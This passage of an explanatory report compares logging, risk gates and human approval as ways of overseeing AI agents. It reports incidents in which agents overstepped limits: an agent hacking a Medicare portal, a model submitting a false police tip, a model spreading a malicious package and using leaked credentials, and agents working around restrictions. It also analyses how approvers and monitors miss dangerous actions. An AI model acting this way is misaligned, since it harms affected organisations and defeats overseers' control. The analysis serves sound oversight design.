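3. Stopping every read for approval costs more than it saves.

All three are roughly true of a query agent working on ordinary sales figures. They become less certain as the data gets more sensitive and people rely more on the answers.

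A query leaves the records unchanged, but nobody can undo a disclosure, and a credential that the agent reads may widen its authority, as at PocketOS. The Mythos 5 incident included a similar step. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database. By then it was doing far more than reading, but it had to read the credentials before it could enter the database that way.

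Correcting a wrong answer helps only if somebody finds the error before anyone acts on the answer. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's agent whether a patient has any recorded drug allergies. The agent queries the wrong table, finds no rows and answers that there are none. The log contains the faulty query, but the answer looks normal, so nobody has a reason to check the log until the patient reacts to a drug. Requiring approval before the query would probably not help either, because the approver would see only a harmless-looking read. It would be more useful to show the nurse which table the answer came from, or to require a second lookup before anyone gives the patient a drug.

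Whether approval saves more than it costs depends on how much harm a bad query can do. Suppose an agent makes 300 read queries a day, and each approval takes 20 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour. Approving all of them costs $100 a day. If one query in 1,000 does $50 of harm and the approver catches half of those, approval saves only $7.50 a day. Now suppose the agent is querying medical files, and one query in 100,000 causes a leak that costs $100,000. If the approver still catches half, approval saves $150 a day, which is more than it costs, even though harmful queries are a hundred times rarer.

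A defender of logging can reply that most of these problems come from giving the agent too much access. The company can restrict which data the agent can read and where its output can go, then log what it does within those limits. For example, engineers can give the agent a version of the customer table without names or medical details and keep credentials out of every folder it can open. A network rule can ensure that answers reach only the analyst who asked. If the agent can't read the medical files, it can't leak them, and nobody has to spend 100 minutes a day approving queries.

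Restricting an agent's access addresses the risks involving disclosure and credentials if the restrictions work. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An alert on any outside connection is an easy way to learn that such a restriction has failed. But restricting access does little about wrong answers. People who use an agent's answers to make medical decisions need a check on the decision as well as a log of the query.

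### Detection delay

The main weakness of post-action review is the delay before anyone notices a problem. How much the delay matters depends on how the harm grows. Dropping a database table does much of its damage immediately, so a quick alert mainly helps people start the recovery sooner. When errors accumulate, more frequent review also limits the harm. If an agent starts sending 40 wrong invoices a day, a weekly review will find the problem after 140 invoices on average, and a daily review after 20.

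In two cases from 2026, the organisation affected by an agent's action did not hear about it for almost three months. In one of them, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false tip that it had seen someone matching the description nearby. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

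Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for the tip, but Anthropic had no control over the spam filter. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

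Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The task required only reading, but the agent had enough authority to write to a government server.

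*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "at this stage" nobody believed it had accessed personal information. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's logs were.

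The delays had different causes:

| Event | Philadelphia police site | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company found the action | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| The company notified the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days after finding it | 10 September, at least 29 days after finding it |
| Total time to notification | 81 days | 83 days |

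Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time. OpenAI documented the breach internally at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Faster log review would have helped in both cases, but OpenAI also needed a deadline for reporting what it found and a better contact to report it to.

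The delay mattered in Australia even if the agent took nothing sensitive, because anyone else who discovered the flaw in Services Australia's server could have used it. The agency apparently did not know about the flaw until OpenAI wrote, and confirmed it only on 15 September. The police in Philadelphia had the tip in their own records but no obvious way of knowing that an AI model had written it. An organisation affected by an agent's mistake may depend entirely on the agent's operator to recognise it.

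Both companies' logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the events months later, down to the wording of the tip. They also led to changes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### When a log can justify a change

After reviewing its logs, a company may want to tighten or loosen an agent's controls. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing logs can predict the effect of such a change. In its main example, an agent's tool calls have all run without being blocked, and a separate model has scored each call for risk. The company now wants a gate that blocks calls above a certain score.

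Their method replays every logged run under the new rule until the first call that the gate would have blocked. If the gate would have blocked no calls, the logged outcome still applies. If the gate ends the run at the blocked call, the log can still be enough if the company decides how to count a stopped run. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failed task with no further harm. But if the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the agent's next step would respond to a refusal that isn't in the log. The log alone can then give only a range of possible outcomes.

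Even a gate that ends the run requires a log that records harm at each step. Suppose a run has four calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the gate blocks anything above 0.94. It would stop the run at the third call. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came from the second call, before the gate would have acted, or from the fourth, which the gate would have prevented. In a test on 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues used step-level harm records to certify that the gated agent would do harm in at most 6.4% of runs. Without those records, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. Collecting more runs would not have resolved the ambiguity.

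The largest test used 7,200 logged runs of an agent issuing shell commands in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking a stated policy. It covered two gates that let the agent retry. Approving a gate required 95% confidence that harm would occur in at most 25% of runs and that the agent would complete its task in at least 37%. The log alone could not settle whether to approve either gate, because the harm rate could have been anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5% with the looser gate and from 10.0% to 45.1% with the stricter one.

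Zhao and colleagues then restored saved copies of the sandbox from just before each blocked call and reran only what followed. The reruns gave estimates of 27.9% for the looser gate and 15.8% for the stricter one. The rates were 28.8% and 16.5% when the gates ran live, so the reruns had correctly led them to reject the looser gate and approve the stricter one. The reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions. A simpler analysis of the log, which treated each refusal as the end of the run, would have led them to approve the looser gate.

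That reading failed because it left out what agents do after a refusal. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A log recorded before a restriction existed cannot include the workarounds that agents will try in response to it.

Zhao and colleagues found other changes whose effects they could not determine from old logs. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so a company that upgrades its agent can't assume the old agent's record applies to the new one. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in the prompt, it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted from the logs.

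The experiments covered models from one family, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, that were not trying to evade oversight. They ran in the shell sandbox and a simulated airline booking system. The researchers checked that they had restored the sandbox's files correctly, but a real company's agent may also have sent emails or made payments, which nobody can reset for a rerun. The percentages therefore don't transfer to other agents. The point about refusals is more general, because it follows from what the log leaves out.

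A log is also limited as evidence when a company wants to relax its oversight. Suppose an engineer has reviewed 200 of the maintenance agent's proposed deletions, approved 197 and refused three, and the company is considering whether to let future deletions run with only a log. The record of the 197 is useful if the model stays the same and doesn't behave differently once approval is no longer required. But the log doesn't show what would have happened if the three refused deletions had run, and those are the ones the engineer thought were mistakes.

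## Approval before the action: how it works and what it costs

The engineer could refuse those three deletions only because the software held them back first. Holding an action back takes more machinery than recording it. The software has to hold the request, reach a suitable person, show that person what the action would do, and then run exactly what they allowed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 systems they surveyed stop for approval, though the typical prompt shows little more than one raw command.

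### One deletion, from proposal to log

Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to remove the tables left over from a data import in March. The agent searches the production database and proposes to drop a table called "bookings_import". A well-designed system would then go through these steps:

1. The harness recognises a deletion in production, holds the request and saves an exact copy of it.
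2. The approval software shows an authorised person the target and the expected effects.
3. That person approves or refuses before a deadline.
4. After an approval, the harness checks that neither the request nor the facts behind it have changed.
5. The database runs the saved request once.
6. The harness logs the request, the approver's identity, the decision, the times and the result.

A developer could instead instruct the agent in the chat to ask before it deletes anything. But the agent might ignore that instruction like any other, or take "yes, go ahead" as permission for a different step. Surapani et al. and Nannini et al. both place such limits outside the model.

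The safest place to enforce approval is at the credential. An approval service can hold the only credential that allows deletions in production and use it only for approved requests. The agent then can't delete the table even if it bypasses the harness and calls the database directly. Requiring approval within the agent's own tools would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent used a stray token.

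An approval system also needs a way to decide which requests to hold. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fixed rules instead of a language model. Planted text that misleads the agent could also mislead a second model into rating the request as low-risk. Fixed rules can still miss dangerous operations that nobody listed.

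The harness should save the approval, including who gave it, before it releases the deletion request, and should stop if the save fails. Otherwise, a deletion could run without a record, and nobody could later tell whether someone had approved it or it had bypassed the approval step.

### Tying the approval to the action

The saved copy protects against changes to an action's arguments between approval and execution. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) were able to measure this weakness in eight agent frameworks. In four of them, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. The researchers point to European payment rules as a model. Under those rules, the code a customer uses to approve a remote payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

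*ADR-132*, a design record for the open-source website management system TYPO3, describes a related fault in the project's own agent software. On a test screen, a person could approve a step that the screen had never displayed, because the screen sent back only the run's identifier and the person's answer. The corrected design computes a fingerprint of the pending step when it is displayed and again at the final check, and accepts an approval only if the two match.

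The arguments can also stay the same while the circumstances change. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion because nothing uses the table, but before it runs, a colleague connects the billing system to the table. Bhadane and Yerramsetti (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap. Their system records the facts an approval relied on, cancels the approval if a logged change affects any of them, and checks again immediately before the action runs.

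In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that had become invalid. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the test illustrates the method but doesn't show how much a company would gain from it. Both researchers also work for a vendor. A recheck catches only changes that somebody recorded. If the colleague told nobody about the billing system, the approval would still look valid.

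An expiry time is a cruder protection against unrecorded changes. If the approval lapses after 15 minutes, less can change before the deletion runs. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. They also warn that asking people to reauthorise too often leads them to grant broad permissions that the software remembers.

An approval should also work only once. Suppose the agent drops a table with the engineer's approval but never receives confirmation. A nightly job then creates a new table with the same name, and the agent repeats its request. The parameters match those the engineer approved, but the second deletion would destroy data that did not exist at the time of the approval.

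### When nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager and, if nobody responds, usually blocking the operation. If unanswered requests were approved by default, an agent working overnight would make every deletion it requested while the staff slept. Without a deadline, a request could sit in a queue until someone clearing a backlog approved it, long after the reasons for it had changed.

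Refusal by default works well for deletions because an obsolete table can almost always stay another day. It works less well for urgent repairs, where doing nothing can do more harm than acting.

The harness also has to give the agent a clear result when the deadline passes. An agent that receives only an error may try another way to do the same thing, as the workarounds in Anthropic's October report suggest. The harness can mark the deletion as refused and let the agent continue with steps that don't depend on it. Meanwhile, the database keeps rejecting deletions from the agent's own credential.

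### Who approves

The approver should have the authority to perform the action themselves. Otherwise, junior staff could use the agent to do things their own accounts forbid. For the most damaging actions, many policies require approval from two people. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives a sample policy that requires two approvals within 30 minutes for any action whose name begins with "delete_" or "write_production_". The rule is easy to check, but it depends on accurate names. It would have missed the Prisma command that wiped a live database, because that command's name suggested a comparison.

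Security specialists applied the two-person rule to backups before AI agents were common. myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces a control from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. The control requires two qualified people to carry out any deletion of designated backup data. Both must know enough to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policy, and the organisation should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

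A second approver protects against one careless or dishonest person, or one stolen account. The protection is weaker when both people rely on the same misleading summary, or when the second assumes the first has checked everything. It therefore helps to hide the first person's decision until the second has decided.

Two approvers can also each know something the other doesn't. The engineer who gave the agent its task knows what the task was meant to achieve, and the person responsible for the bookings data knows which services use the table to be deleted.

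The engineer also has a reason to say yes, because an approval finishes the job. Software teams already deal with this conflict through segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, explains that this means someone other than a change's author must approve it. When an agent writes the change, the engineer who assigned the work still seems too involved to approve it, even if a company could argue that the engineer is a separate person. The engineer chose the task and benefits from its completion, so for a production deletion the deciding approval should come from someone whose deadlines and bonus don't depend on it.

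### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the approver receives only the question "Allow this command?" and the instruction to drop "bookings_import". The name fits the task, so approving looks reasonable. The same request could instead include the following:

| Item | What the approver sees | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Remove the tables left over from the March import" | The agent has misread or widened the task |
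| Exact action | Drop the table "bookings_import" and everything in it | The agent has picked the wrong table |
| Environment | Production | The agent assumed it was working on a test copy |
| Records affected | 1,240,000 rows, the latest added six minutes ago | Something still uses the table |
| Backup | Made at 02:00 today; last test restore 14 months ago | Recovery may fail, or lose today's records |

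The import ended in March, but the table received a new row six minutes ago. Part of the live service evidently now depends on the table, and an approver who notices this will refuse. The backup row should also worry the approver, because a backup that nobody has recently restored may be incomplete or unreadable.

The harness should get the environment, row count and backup date from the systems themselves, and copy the engineer's request word for word. If the agent writes the whole approval request, the approver is judging the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, if the PocketOS agent did mistake the volume for a staging one, its request would have described it as staging. The harness can add the agent's explanation under a separate label.

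Surapani and colleagues would also show the approver the kinds of data involved, the limits of the delegated task and the sources that influenced the request. An approver who sees the sources could notice that the idea of deleting a table came from a comment on a support ticket and not from the engineer. They would let the approver allow the action once, narrow its scope, edit its arguments or refuse it.

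A preview can supply some of this information. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that does a trial run and shows what would change before changing anything. The software raises the risk rating by one level if the action affects more than ten records and by another if nobody can undo it, and lowers the rating if the action affects only one record. Such a preview would reveal the missing condition described earlier, because an update meant for one customer would show hundreds of thousands of affected records. Previews work less well for scripts, whose effects may depend on variables that aren't set until the script runs.

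More information helps the reviewer only up to a point. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends giving the reviewer the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run, which could fill many pages for a long task. AWS's security guidance suggests storing the full material where the reviewer can open it and highlighting the main factors in the request. For the deletion, the request should start with the time of the last write and can link to the forty queries that led to the proposal.

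Current products mostly give people too little information to judge the action they are approving. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default asked for permission with almost no context, while Claude Code displayed the raw command. The most informative displays, such as line-by-line comparisons of file changes, accompanied file edits and plans. Shell commands can do more damage but usually had no such display.

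### Approving a plan, a batch or a single action

An approver can judge the March cleanup at three levels of detail. One is a plan, which might read "find the tables left over from the import, check that nothing uses them, delete them, and report the space saved". The plan shows the purpose and order of the work, so the approver can object to the whole idea before the agent spends hours on it. But the agent has not yet chosen the tables, and after approval it can choose the wrong ones, skip the usage check when a query fails, or change the plan because of something it reads.

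A batch is a list of specific actions, such as deleting 30 named tables. Listing them together makes an odd item easier to spot, because one table of live bookings stands out among 29 with "temp" in their names. It also shows the total effect, which nobody sees when the same deletions arrive one at a time over an afternoon. But if the reviewer can only approve or refuse the whole list, doubts about one table force them to refuse 29 good deletions or accept the doubtful one. The reviewer should therefore be able to remove single items. The harness should also recheck each table just before deleting it, since someone may start using it while the agent is still deleting others.

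When a person approves each action separately, they see its exact parameters, and conditions have the least time to change before it runs. But they may lose sight of the larger task, and the number of requests grows quickly. Wang and colleagues observe that one instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. As prompts accumulate, approvers become less attentive. This approval fatigue can undo the advantage of seeing every action.

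Many products let users reduce the number of prompts by choosing "always allow". The user then has to predict whether all later actions will be acceptable instead of judging one, and each such choice widens what the agent can do without asking. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine work if each one covers a specific command, type of parameter or resource, and if the company using the agent can audit and revoke it. It advises against permissions that cover a whole class of operations. For example, permission to drop tables named "temp_" in staging would meet these conditions, unlike permission to drop tables in general.

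The levels can be combined. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. For the March cleanup, a person could approve the plan in the morning and the exact list of tables in the afternoon, while the agent runs read-only queries in between without approval. The person would then make two decisions instead of dozens.

### The cost of waiting

Approval takes staff time, and the agent often waits even longer for a decision. Suppose an agent proposes 12 deletions a day, and a reviewer takes an average of 40 minutes to start each review and five minutes to complete it. The reviews take one hour of staff time a day, but the total wait is nine hours. A second approver doubles the staff time. If two named approvers each have an 80% chance of answering within 30 minutes, independently of each other, both will answer in time for only 64% of requests. Allowing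 any two of five qualified people to approve raises this to 99%, but not at night, when all five are likely to be asleep.

Other steps may depend on the one awaiting approval. If the deletion has to free storage for a data import, and the import feeds a morning report, one unanswered request delays all three. The agent can do unrelated work in the meantime if its harness supports that. AWS warns developers to run the wait in the background, because its AgentCore service shuts down a session that doesn't respond to health checks for 15 minutes. The harness should also wait for approval before opening a database transaction, because an open transaction can lock records that customers need.

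Research on software teams suggests that some forms of approval delay work and do little to prevent failures. DORA's 2019 study found that approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed software delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. The delays led teams to release larger batches less often, which was associated with more failures. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also linked external approval to slower recovery from failures and called it "worse than having no change approval process at all".

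These findings are correlations, and they concern people changing code, which teams can test beforehand and usually reverse, whereas a dropped database table is harder to reverse. DORA still recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests, so its evidence is mainly against approval by people too far from the work to understand it. The finding about batches may apply more directly to agents, because engineers who have to wait an hour for each approval will be tempted to request 30 deletions at once or give the agent a standing permission.

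Waiting for approval does the most harm during an outage. Suppose a booking service fails at night, each minute of downtime costs $500, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and read the agent's request. Waiting for approval costs $10,000. If the agent proposes restarting a server, and one restart in 20 is a mistake that costs $2,000, the expected loss from acting at once is only $100, and the agent should go ahead. If it proposes overwriting the live database with last night's backup, and a wrong diagnosis would lose $400,000 of bookings, the same error rate gives an expected loss of $20,000. Waiting is worthwhile in that case, but only if the engineer would catch more than half of the wrong diagnoses.

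Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a setting separate from the agent's permissions determines whether it must ask before acting. In review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and Microsoft recommends this mode for production systems. In a sample request from an earlier version of the documentation, *Run modes*, the agent proposes restarting a production application and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

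That version made review the default for responding to incidents. A later version, Microsoft's *Run modes*, makes autonomous action the default and allows only administrators to approve actions in review mode. A customer who never changes the setting gets faster repairs but less control. That seems a sensible trade for restarts, but according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can carry out any Azure command-line operation its permissions allow.

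A company can approve a short list of reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting a server or adding capacity, and still require a person to approve each deletion or restore. The SRE Agent's read commands run without approval, so it can finish its diagnosis before the engineer logs in. Similarly, NIST's two-person rule for audit records does not apply when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

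### Requests that come too late

An approval stop is worthwhile only if a refusal changes what happens. Zhu and Cai pointed out that a request made after the irreversible step is only a notification. Surapani and colleagues count it as a failure of timing when a confirmation arrives after the agent has prepared an irreversible transaction.

Designers can easily place an approval request too late by accident, because the irreversible step may come before the one that looks dangerous. Suppose an agent preparing to delete a table of bookings clears out old backups to make space, and asks for approval only when it is ready to delete the table. A refusal saves the table, but the company has already lost its means of recovery. If the agent instead starts by copying the bookings to an outside archive, the approver can still keep the original but can't take back the customers' details from the archive's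 operator. In both cases, the agent should ask for approval before the first step that nobody can fully undo.

Telling someone afterwards is still useful because recovery can start sooner. AWS's guidance has a separate "notify" tier for medium-risk actions, which go ahead while the operator is informed. The log should also distinguish notifications from approvals. If it records a late request as an approval, an auditor will wrongly conclude that a person could have prevented the deletion.

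## How often human approvers catch dangerous actions

Requiring approval protects production data only if the approver refuses harmful requests. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. In the earlier example of an agent querying medical files, approval was worthwhile because the approver caught half of the harmful queries. In experiments, people supervising agents have caught anywhere from about one in seven harmful requests to three in four.

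### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The lowest figure comes from the largest controlled test, which Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to code in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Claude Code asked them for permission as it worked, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

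The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated reviewer in which a separate model allows or blocks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the overlap give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

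Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so the testers would have added six to the 937 that the software caught by itself.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this drop but not all of the missed commands, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

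The sample is large enough that chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The set-up raises bigger doubts. Testers could correctly assume that nothing in a study environment would do real damage, so they had little reason to read each prompt closely. The prompts were also frequent and almost all harmless, which is typical of a coding session but not of a queue of production deletions. Anthropic published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default a week later. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some safeguard. But the article doesn't list the dangerous commands, and other commands might have given either side a different score.

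The experiment is still good evidence that people who answer a stream of mostly harmless prompts provide weak protection. Willison (2026) accepts this conclusion but notes that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If the approver in the medical-files example caught 13.6% of the harmful queries instead of half, approval would save about $41 a day and cost $100.

It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who receives two deletion requests a week for a database they are responsible for, and who can see the row count and the time of the last write. That engineer has more to lose and better information. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* it calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. The low catch rate early in the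 sessions also suggests that making requests rare may not be enough to get people to read them.

### Higher catch rates in other studies

People did better in three other studies, where harmful requests were far more common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and 34 of the participants had to approve or deny every action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

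| Study | Who reviewed | Harmful requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers in a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a timed game | About 34% | 66.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers | 50% | 45.0% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with the best display |

Wauters' players knew that the game was about spotting threats, and on average half the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe. A person approving production changes may go months without seeing an unsafe request. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but the higher catch rates probably overstate how often approvers catch dangerous actions in everyday work.

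Yan's figure also depends on what counts as harmful. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. They may have thought it was a helpful extra. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is more clearly harmful, and 12 of the 34 approved that.

People catch dangerous commands much more often when the commands look dangerous. In the game, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk. They missed 35% of the commands that reached beyond the task, for instance by reading a file of cloud credentials. The command they missed most often ran a script with an ordinary name, "analyze", which sent data to an outside server. Wauters reports that players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Several of the data losses described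 earlier, including the Prisma case, also began with commands that looked routine.

A better display helps. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user wants an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to build the attachment from the raw invoice rows instead, and it then asks to send an ordinary-looking file to the approved auditor. Nothing in that last request reveals the problem. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

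| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

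Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Whether rearranging it helped further is uncertain, because the adjusted effect could have been anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about four. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays. The study supports showing the approver the original request and the facts about the target, although reviewers then took some extra seconds and refused a few more legitimate requests.

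A display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed faults that produced no visible failure, and were often highly confident when they missed them. An approver's assurance that a request looked fine is therefore weak evidence that they examined it.

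### What approval rates can show

Outside experiments, usually nobody knows which requests were dangerous, so companies tend to report what share of requests people approve. Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March 2026. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts, more than Claude Code's users do. Two reviewers could also both approve 97% but differ in how well they catch the dangerous command. One might read carefully and refuse it along with 29 others that looked odd, while the other refuses 30 prompts at random and has a 3% chance of stopping it. The rise in the approval rate since March could reflect less attention or models that make fewer bad requests.

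Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rejected plan may not be dangerous, since the user may just prefer another design. Still, the figure suggests that users read some requests closely enough to object, perhaps because plans appear less often than requests to approve a command and explain what the agent intends to do.

The approval rate also excludes actions that run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything.

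*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall in both groups). People who lose files are more likely to write a report than people who don't, so the counts can't show how often review fails. They do suggest that users turning prompts off is a bigger problem than users misreading them. The two problems are connected, because people often turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them.

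### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

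The comparison has a selection problem because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 96 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the worse record despite its lower percentage. The safety systems could equally have flagged more manual sessions than auto-mode ones. Without the number of flagged and total sessions in each mode, we can't tell which mode was safer overall.

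Users also chose their own mode. Cautious users may keep manual approval for their most sensitive systems, where mistakes are more serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Some of the harmful actions may never have reached a person, because users in manual mode can still have standing rules that let commands through. The result is compatible with the experiment's but adds little to it.

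### What practitioners report about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, studies how software practitioners handle permission requests. It draws on interviews with 18 people between June and August, nine of them in Sweden, and on a survey based on their answers. The survey drew 115 usable responses, and 107 of those respondents answered the questions about permissions.

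Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. About three-quarters check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% do the same for unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another described approving whatever the agent produced when a deadline was three hours away.

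The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and referrals, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. Respondents probably also overstated how carefully they read. Nearly half said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The people and situations differed, but the gap is wide enough that a survey is a poor substitute for testing whether people catch dangerous commands.

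The answers about which requests get more attention are more useful. If people do look harder at deletions and surprises, their catch rate should be higher for a production deletion than for an ordinary command. Based on the interviews, *Let the Agent Do It?* also advises developers whose software learns from past approvals not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a user who has approved the same request 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

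### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Approval fatigue builds up within a session, and rest may cure it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also damages, more slowly, the abilities that supervision requires.

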